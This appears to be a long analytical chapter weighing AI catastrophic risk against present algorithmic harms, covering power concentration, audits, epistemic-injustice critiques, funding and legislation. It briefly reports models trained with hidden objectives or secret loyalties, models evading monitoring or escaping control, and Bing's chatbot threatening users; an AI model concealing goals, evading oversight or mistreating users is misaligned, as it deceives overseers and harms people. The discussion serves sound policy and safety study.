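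The clearest change is in state surveillance, which used to need many people. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 residents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to look for apparent support for Hamas in the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. At an hour per account, one official would need about 28 years to check 50,000 accounts.

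*From Democracies to Autocracies* also cites China's social credit system as an example of mass surveillance by AI. The example is weaker than it sounds, because much of the system consists of separate blacklists and records of whether companies obey regulations, and it gives citizens no single national score.

These developments make the first of the four steps easier, but they do not show that the rest will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. In 2026, most governments still relied on human soldiers and officials, and voters in democracies could still replace their leaders. The case for acting early is that restoring these checks would be much harder than keeping them.

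### Safety measures that concentrate power

People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous may still disagree about what to do, because some measures against other AI disasters would concentrate power further. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical example in which there is a 1% chance that terrorists will soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

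Suppose a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction, but the loss of freedom would make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Someone who aimed only to avoid existential catastrophe would still accept it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as one. The paper concludes that longtermists should also care about how power and values are distributed in any future that gets locked in. Accepting would be better if the risk of extinction were above 5%. The comparison also treats lost freedom as a percentage of value, which a relational egalitarian may not accept.

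A single national AI project presents a similar choice. It would end the race between domestic companies, so its managers could pause without losing to a rival at home. But it would also put the strongest AI under one chain of command. Suppose the project would cut the chance of extinction through loss of control from 5% to 3%, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 4%. If dictatorship were as bad as extinction, the project would raise the combined risk from 6% to 7%. If dictatorship were half as bad, the project would lower the weighted risk from 5.5% to 5%. Officials who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about the project because they differ on how bad dictatorship would be.

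Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while accumulative risks need many separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Her proposal to combine the two seems sensible, but someone would still have to keep the central body from becoming a dangerous concentration of power itself.

Spreading AI as widely as possible would not solve the problem either. A company that published its strongest model for anyone to download would give up its exclusive access, but it could not recall the model if terrorists used it to design a virus.

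| Policy | Effect on misuse and loss of control | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | A regulator can block unsafe models | Small rivals may be unable to afford one |
| Secrecy about models | Thieves and terrorists find them harder to copy | Outsiders find abuses harder to detect |
| Single national project | The domestic race ends | One chain of command controls the strongest AI |
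| Free release of models | Anyone can misuse them, and nobody can recall them | More people have the same abilities |
| Outside audits | Auditors may find dangerous behaviour | Auditors may find secret loyalties |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report hidden defects | Staff can report plots |

### Audits and whistleblowers

Outside audits serve both aims best if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed because it could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. A company that allowed auditors only to chat with its models might therefore get a clean report on a model with a hidden loyalty. A real plotter would also hide the loyalty more carefully than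 researchers who wanted to learn from the test.

Auditors appointed by a president may not report that a model is loyal to that president. Several teams answering separately to the legislature, the courts and foreign partners would be harder to corrupt, though each extra team could also leak the model. For governments' own use of AI, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public reporting, independent boards that can withdraw permission, and clauses that automatically shut down emergency systems on a fixed date. A fixed end date is useful because rulers often keep new powers after the crisis that justified them.

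Whistleblower protection costs little and reveals few technical secrets if staff can report to a trusted official. In September 2025, California adopted such protection for some employees who warn of catastrophic risks from their work at the largest AI developers. The law's definition of those risks covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, but it does not mention secret loyalties or the seizure of power. Adding them would be a simple change that both sides could support.

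The protection works only while a company employs enough people to notice what is going on. If AI systems did nearly all the research, a chief executive could change a model's loyalties without any engineer seeing the instruction. A law could instead require several people from separate organisations to approve any change to the training of the most capable models, so that someone could still refuse.

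## Who decides which risks come first

The officials who divide the ministry's £10 million depend on what other people tell them. Claimants know what the welfare software has done to them, and researchers have views about what more capable systems might do. Some critics argue that governments and funders listen too much to one small group of researchers and too little to people like the claimants. They consider this unjust in itself and a reason to distrust the group's ranking of risks.

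### Epistemic injustice and standpoint theory

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that someone can wrong a person as a knower. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. Prejudice can also silence people in advance, because nobody asks them.

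Fricker uses "hermeneutical injustice" for cases in which a group has had so little influence on its society's ideas that the society has no concept for something its members experience, and they struggle to understand or explain it as a result. For example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only say that she had left for personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Women who met to support her came up with the term "sexual harassment".

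Both wrongs can happen with AI. If an official dismisses Amina's complaint about her fraud score because he assumes that claimants lie, he does her a testimonial injustice. If he doubts it because the records contradict her, he may be mistaken, but he is not prejudiced. Ruth might suffer a hermeneutical injustice, because someone rejected by a hundred employers would probably blame herself if she had never heard that they might all use the same program.

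Standpoint theory, which feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins developed, holds that a person's social position can give her knowledge that others lack. A live-in cleaner, for example, learns how her employers live, while they may know nothing about her home. Most standpoint theorists think that poor or oppressed people do not gain this insight automatically but have to compare their experiences and work out what they have in common, as Wood's supporters did.

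### The charge against AI safety

Critics argue that a small, well-funded group of like-minded people strongly influences which AI risks governments take seriously. They say people harmed by current AI systems have little influence, because those in charge do not believe them or do not ask them. If this is true, it wrongs the people who go unheard. It probably also makes the ranking of risks less accurate, because it leaves out what these people know.

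Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their opening example is a hypothetical student who at each step meets people who already share the community's assumptions. She joins a campus society, reads books about superintelligence, and takes a job building language models because of what she learned in the society. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums.

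Money has helped the community grow. Ahmed and colleagues point to grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

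Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. In their account, the TESCREAL movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and their adherents hope that a superintelligent machine will create a paradise. Adherents also fear that such a machine could destroy everyone, which makes them keener to build it first.

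Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is too broad to explain why someone ranks extinction above bias, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to stop it. The history may better explain why companies are building superintelligence than why other people fear it.

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the study of existential risk from within the field. When they posted a first version in 2021, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's dominant approach combines three views that few people hold together: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being.

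These values affect what the field counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never made another major technological advance, this would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Most people would probably find it absurd to put the two in the same category.

Their evidence about who holds these values is thinner. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. But those members are a different group from today's AI safety researchers, and the survey is too old to describe a field that has grown so much since. The claim that the field is concentrated in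 Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and gets much of its money from very rich donors, is better support for calling it unrepresentative.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to keep studying catastrophes, but they fear that a narrow group will recommend measures that do more harm than good, a danger they call "response risk". They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, borrow methods from the study of natural disasters, and let wider groups of people judge the policies they propose. They would also separate the question of how a catastrophe might happen from that of why extinction would be bad, so that people with different values could work together on the first.

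### Race in 69,290 conference papers

Silva and Oduro (2026) tested part of the critique in *Whose Safety?* by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period, eight mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

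These results depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow one, based on AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper about social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro therefore admit that it is "partly true by construction" that research on race falls under ethics.

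An earlier study classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety that includes general work on reliability. Silva and Oduro counted only 27% of that study's 1,882 safety papers as safety research. The definition in *What Is AI Safety?* is broader still and would include research on racial bias, so race would no longer be missing from the field.

The abstracts' wording is better evidence because it depends less on how anyone sorts the papers. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers in which race was a major topic, and only three used the language of safety to describe the racial harm. So even researchers who study such harms seldom present them as safety problems. This may reflect exclusion or a preference for conferences whose reviewers know the subject.

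Because the models read only titles and abstracts, the study misses papers that discuss race only in the main text. Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running a second language model on samples of the papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities, 0.70 for whether it mentioned harm to people, and 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper to include it. One of the researchers then examined 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73% of them. Errors on this scale make the totals uncertain, but they are unlikely to hide a large body of safety research on race.

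Several of the papers show how the separation can cause harm. Developers use filters and extra training to stop models from producing toxic language. Researchers found that these measures can harm speakers of African American English, but published the work as ethics rather than safety. The standpoint thesis fits this case well. If a filter blocked a joke between friends because it misclassified their dialect as abuse, the friends would notice at once, but a developer who doesn't speak the dialect might assume the filter had correctly blocked an abusive message.

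The same data cast doubt on the claim that safety researchers mainly study extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and two of those were about control, the ministry's alternative to audits. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Some of this work could help prevent a catastrophe, and the count leaves out preprints, journals and companies' own reports, where much of the research on catastrophic risk appears. Even so, the growth in safety papers is not evidence that extinction has taken over AI research.

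Companies' rules for their most capable models fit the critique better. Silva and Oduro report that these rules typically require extra safeguards when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or escape human control. Most don't require them for racial discrimination. Two exceptions are the chip maker NVIDIA, whose rules cover "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere. Company staff write these rules without consulting the public.

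### The word "safety"

Adding racial harm to the list of risks might not satisfy the critics. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) warns them against accepting the word "safety" at all. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs. Murakawa argues that because the policy opposed "lawless" violence, it made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate, while reformers modernised the police and prisons grew.

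Chen fears that campaigners who adopt the language of AI safety will get technical audits and reporting rules, while companies keep collecting people's data and weakening workers' bargaining power. His warning is reasonable, but audits can achieve more than he suggests. The National Physical Laboratory's test measured how much more often the British police software returned wrong matches for Black women, and campaigners now use those figures.

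Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. Wang takes her to be asking whom safety is for. People who fear extinction would reply that it is for everyone, including that woman. They would be correct, but officials would still have to decide whether to spend additional money on protecting her from extinction or from her partner.

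### Two fields that seldom meet

The narrowness of safety researchers' own papers would matter less if they worked closely with people who study present harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The study classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged" because both scores were below 3.

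The label makes this sound more deliberate than it may be. A paper on the mathematics of fair lending may score low simply because it has no reason to discuss rogue AI. The neglect is also mutual. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach, although only about 1.5% of them did so.

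Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check. They also found a difference in methods that bears more directly on the critique. Research that involves affected people in designing a system appears in ethics papers but is almost entirely absent from safety papers.

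AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author links were within one field. Much of the connection between the fields runs through a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

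When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of the concentration in the second figure comes from some people writing many papers with many colleagues. The camps are also less sharply divided than the first figure implies, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had done some work that matched keywords from both fields.

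The studies of research papers show that the two fields are largely separate and that AI safety researchers rarely study the people AI affects. None of the studies measures the researchers' race, sex or wealth, or how often officials disbelieve someone who reports a harm. They therefore give more support to the charge that safety researchers do not ask the people affected than to the charge that prejudice is the reason.

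### How worries vary between groups

Public surveys suggest that worry about extinction extends beyond a privileged few. In a 2025 YouGov poll, about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Wariness of AI in general is not limited to the rich either. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 59% of Americans with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000.

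People who are more exposed to a present harm do seem to worry about it more. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people in Britain were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. The critics would expect this, as would anyone who knew that facial recognition has tended to make more errors with Black and Asian faces.

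In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55% of American AI experts and 55% of the public were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. But the experts were much more hopeful about AI overall. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next twenty years. The advice of a mostly male expert panel may therefore partly reflect its makeup.

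A country's wealth does not fully explain how concerned its people are about AI. Pew's survey of 25 countries later that year found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

These surveys give the critique limited support, because their questions cover each worry separately or AI in general. Someone can fear extinction and still want the ministry to spend its money on audits. To learn which worry poor or minority groups would put first, researchers would have to ask them to choose, and the wording might affect the answers. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which ordinary people's views about extinction matched experts' arguments in some contexts but depended heavily on how the questions were framed.

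### Where a belief comes from

Safety researchers can answer that a belief's origin does not show that it is false. The same answer applies to Torres's explanation of why the elite fears extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept this and write that we cannot judge whether a view is right by how representative it is.

Critics can reply that where an opinion comes from still affects how much weight it deserves. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn her if it is real than if it isn't. Ten independent warnings should raise her estimate to about 91%. If nine of the experts are only repeating what the first wrote on a forum, it should rise to about 2%. A survey that finds hundreds of researchers in agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The same applies to agreement among ethics researchers who read one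 another's papers and conclude that the chance of catastrophe is negligible.

The reply is weaker where outsiders can check the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, does not have to rely on longtermists to know that its systems were broken into. When the evidence consists of logs, experiments and published methods, officials can judge it without knowing its authors' social ties.

No experiment can settle a question of value, such as whether a billion years of peace without new technology would be a catastrophe. If a few people define "existential catastrophe" to include that outcome and then persuade governments to make preventing existential catastrophe a priority, they have made a moral choice for everyone else. The critics are right to ask who gave them the authority. But the answer may not change which risks come first, since most people would agree that eight billion deaths are a catastrophe.

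### What experience can contribute

Another reply is that being harmed by an AI system does not make someone an expert on future ones. A welfare claimant knows how the welfare office treats her, but she doesn't know whether a model could hide its aims from the engineers who test it, so it would be odd to ask her about that.

Officials can also take a person's testimony seriously and still give another problem priority. Silva and Oduro quote an interview in which *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks Gebru had described. Hinton said he believed machines replacing us as "the apex intelligence" were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He did not say Gebru was wrong about bias. If he believed her but ranked another danger higher, he may have been wrong about probabilities or values, but he did not commit a testimonial injustice.

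Critics can accept that technical questions need technical experts and still object that the ministry's decision includes other questions. An engineer may be the best person to judge whether a model could evade its monitoring, but it is less clear who knows how officials will respond to an alarm. Some engineers have never worked in an office that kept using software after people complained about it, but claimants and caseworkers have seen this happen. Their experience could improve a plan to prevent loss of control that assumes managers will act on every warning.

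Data workers have relevant knowledge too. They know when a target of hundreds of ratings a day leaves no time to read carefully. If hurried ratings taught a model to give answers that merely look safe, the workers might suspect it before anyone at the company did.

Someone has to decide how many wrongful benefit stoppages are as bad as one death, or how much extra weight the worse off should get. The earlier comparison between audits and other programmes depended on such figures. Engineers have no special authority to set them. Claimants do not have the final say either, but they can correct an official who thinks losing a month's payments is a minor inconvenience.

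Under this answer, affected people have a part in the decision but do not judge every question in it. The answer also limits what the critics can claim, because if Amina's knowledge concerns institutions and the severity of present harms, she cannot use it to show that the chance of an AI takeover is small.

### Táíwò and the people outside the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts much of standpoint theory but objects to a common way of applying it. His 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* describes how people in universities, newsrooms and campaign groups try to make up for past exclusion by deferring to whoever in the room is from a marginalized group. A white acquaintance once suggested that he write about a subject because he was Black, although neither of them had lived the kind of life it concerned. He points out that people in such rooms have usually passed through many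 filters, such as schools, visas and job interviews. Prisoners, refugees and people without clean water are seldom there, so deferring to the people present may do nothing for them.

Safety researchers can raise the same objection against their critics. A professor of AI ethics at a Californian university may come from Nairobi and still know little about labelling videos there. She may also have no mandate from the villagers who would die in a pandemic engineered with AI's help. If officials let academics like her decide what poor people need, a small group would still be setting the priorities.

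Silva and Oduro's data suggest that the warning applies to AI ethics. Of their 4,226 ethics papers, 949 were mainly about privacy and 883 about the fair distribution of goods such as loans and jobs. Only 58 were mainly about labour and data work and 27 about surveillance and policing, together 2% of the total. Many of the papers came from technical conferences, where fairness is often treated as a mathematical problem, and some may have covered workers or policing as a secondary topic. Still, the field rarely focuses on these harms, though they feature prominently in its public case against AI safety. More than half of the 254 papers on race referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming any.

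The critics can answer that Táíwò attacks deference but does not want to leave decisions with whoever holds power now. He wants people to build institutions that include those who are now shut out. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water supply in 2014. Residents complained that the water was foul, but state officials told them it was safe. The residents worked with scientists from Virginia Tech, whose tests found dangerous levels of lead. Neither group had to defer to the other, since the residents had noticed the problem first and the scientists could prove what it was.

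A ministry could try something similar when it divides its budget, perhaps by choosing a panel of citizens at random and letting them question engineers, claimants and caseworkers. Cremer and Kemp favour such deliberation. But random selection alone might not include the people the critics have in mind. In the hypothetical country, 100,000 of the ten million residents are migrant claimants, so a random panel of a hundred people would include one on average and would have a 37% chance of including none.

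The organisers could reserve ten places for migrant claimants, pay everyone for their time and provide interpreters. Those ten would make up a tenth of the panel, although their group is a hundredth of the population. That would be hard to justify if the panel decided everything by majority vote, but much easier if their main task is to tell the other ninety what the software does, since a lone claimant in a room of a hundred might be too nervous to speak. Data workers in Nairobi would still have no seat, and the ministry would have to pay someone to go and ask them.

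## Whether the two causes compete

The ministry has to choose between audits and control research because it has only £10 million, but society as a whole has no fixed budget for the two causes. Public alarm about extinction could draw money and attention away from the problem of biased software, have no effect on it, or help by making people take AI more seriously. Critics usually expect the alarm to draw money and attention away. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

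### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' argument from interviews, editorials and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy and call for self-regulation.
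3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians aim their bills at AI systems that may exist one day.

If talk of existential risk has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives influenced policy long before this debate, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. AI companies also respond to embarrassing problems in their current products. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians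 also still act on present harms. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that there may be some distraction. For instance, a developer worried about bias might clean its training data, while one worried about loss of control might think this a waste of time.

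One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and is therefore a party to the dispute. This does not make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check what the reconstruction omits. The four effects concern hype, publicity and politics, not grants or jobs, so money and researchers could still move from one cause to the other even if none of these effects were real. The reconstruction also omits the complaint that governments and funders neglected present harms long before they heard about extinction.

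### Public attention

The best evidence about public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

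The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

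*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read only five headlines, which is unlike following the news for years, and they rated each risk separately, so they never had to choose between them. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

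Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked at what happened after extinction became front-page news that spring. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to AI ethics organisations. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak. ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so interest in AI ethics might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. The review also covered only the first months, and foundations can take longer to change their priorities.

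### Money and researchers

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some funders give through others, so the same money can be counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, but the $1 billion is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI.

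The sums for present harms look much smaller. Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In May 2026, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* named the first recipients of the coalition's pooled fund. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, each got $500,000. The coalition also supports journalism, education and the arts, so only part of its money will go to work on harms to disadvantaged groups.

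On these figures, AI safety will receive more than 18 times as much in 2026 as the coalition pledged per year. The true ratio may be very different, because the comparison leaves out government grants, university budgets, companies' own spending, and civil rights groups that work on AI alongside other issues. But the missing money would have to be very large to close the gap.

A large funding gap does not show that one cause took money from the other. Much of the safety money comes from a few donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who want to prevent catastrophes. If they stopped worrying about AI, they might not pay for software audits instead. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and his wife largely finance, makes grants in about a dozen areas, including global health, so its spending on AI safety may compete more with malaria nets than with AI ethics. Some of its AI spending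 also helps pay for nets. According to Manifund, it donates the shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on.

The two causes are more likely to compete directly when one body funds both. A government research council that announces £20 million for "AI risk" will have to reject some proposals on bias if it accepts more on loss of control.

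Researchers' time is also limited. Roytburg and Miller include talent among the resources that critics say AI safety diverts. Silva and Oduro report that ethics stayed at 5–7% of papers at leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 while safety grew rapidly, so safety's growth did not reduce ethics' share. Safety may still have attracted students who would otherwise have studied discrimination. A survey could ask new safety researchers what they would have worked on instead, though people can't always answer such questions accurately.

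### Laws on discrimination and catastrophe

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk. As adopted in 2024, it had 44 articles on high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, lending, welfare, policing and migration. Companies that make these systems must, among other things, check their data for bias. Only six articles dealt with general-purpose models, and only the makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Present harms therefore get far more space in the law. But the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 until December 2027 or later.

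American states have mostly dealt with the two subjects in separate laws:

| State law | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Not covered | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Not covered | Similar duties, from January 2027 |
| Texas, HB 149 (2025) | Bans AI systems built to discriminate unlawfully | Not covered |
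| Illinois, HB 3773 (in force since January 2026) | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | Not covered |
| Colorado, SB 205 (2024) | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Not covered |

The Texas law would not help Ruth, because nobody meant to discriminate against her. The Illinois law might, since it covers unintended effects. Colorado's law was the most ambitious of the five on discrimination, but legislators postponed it in 2025.

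Legislators in Europe and Colorado delayed rules on discrimination while rules on catastrophic risk went ahead, and critics could see a pattern in this. Newsom's decisions in the autumn of 2025 seem to fit it, since he signed SB 53 and vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. But his decisions in 2024, on which Swoboda and colleagues relied, went the other way, so neither year is much of a guide.

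The reasons politicians gave had little to do with extinction. Newsom objected that the bill would burden businesses that used harmless tools, and Colorado's legislators acted after businesses complained about costs. A law on catastrophic risk affects a handful of AI developers, but a law on hiring software affects thousands of employers, many of whom will lobby against it. That alone could make the hiring law harder to pass.

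Many opponents of AI regulation object to laws on both discrimination and catastrophe. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, which would have blocked both kinds. Groups from both camps campaigned against the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Legislators' time is limited, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, so the two causes probably compete for it to some extent. In these cases, however, opposition from business seems to have hindered rules on discrimination more than fear of extinction did.

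### Effort inside companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a language model to classify 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to the universities. They also published little on how products affect people once in use. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted eight papers on misinformation from the companies and 53 from the universities.

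They blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, but counting papers cannot show how much each contributes. A company has a reason not to publish evidence that its product discriminates, whether or not its staff fear extinction. Alignment research may also help with present harms. Gao and colleagues, for example, suspected that changes in later training explained why newer models no longer favoured White job applicants.

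The evidence about jobs is mostly anecdotal. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. Managers at the time were under pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept other staff who worked on responsible AI.

Companies have also cut teams that worked on catastrophic risks. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later. These cases fit the explanation that companies cut whatever slows down their products. Testing the critics' explanation would require yearly figures for how many people each company employed to work on bias and on loss of control.

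### Neglect without distraction

Critics can accept that nobody has measured much distraction from algorithmic harms and still object that these harms are neglected. Bristow and colleagues report that many people who spent their careers warning about them struggled to attract attention and funding, and that some suffered professionally for doing so. If governments paid little attention to these harms before 2023 and pay little now, the harms are still neglected even though attention has not fallen.

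Before-and-after comparisons can also miss losses. Suppose a foundation spent £1 million on welfare audits in 2022 and £1.5 million in 2024. If it would have spent £3 million in 2024 without its new interest in extinction risk, the audits lost £1.5 million even though their budget grew by half. Grunewald's review could not rule out losses of this kind.

The complaint that present harms have long been neglected is different from the complaint that AI tail risks distract from them. The Dutch tax authority was already using nationality to look for fraud when few politicians had heard of AI safety, so fear of extinction cannot explain what it did. If present harms have always received too little money, the ministry has a reason to spend more on them, but not yet a reason to take that money from control research rather than from the budget that buys the welfare software.

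### The statement organisers' reply

Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the charge of distraction in *Time*. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that societies must tackle present and future harms together because many have the same causes. They compare AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and today's disasters while trying to prevent worse ones.

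Some argue that AI tail risks and harms to disadvantaged groups share two causes. The first is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a US hospital algorithm used cost as a stand-in for patients' need for care. The second is competition without enough accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

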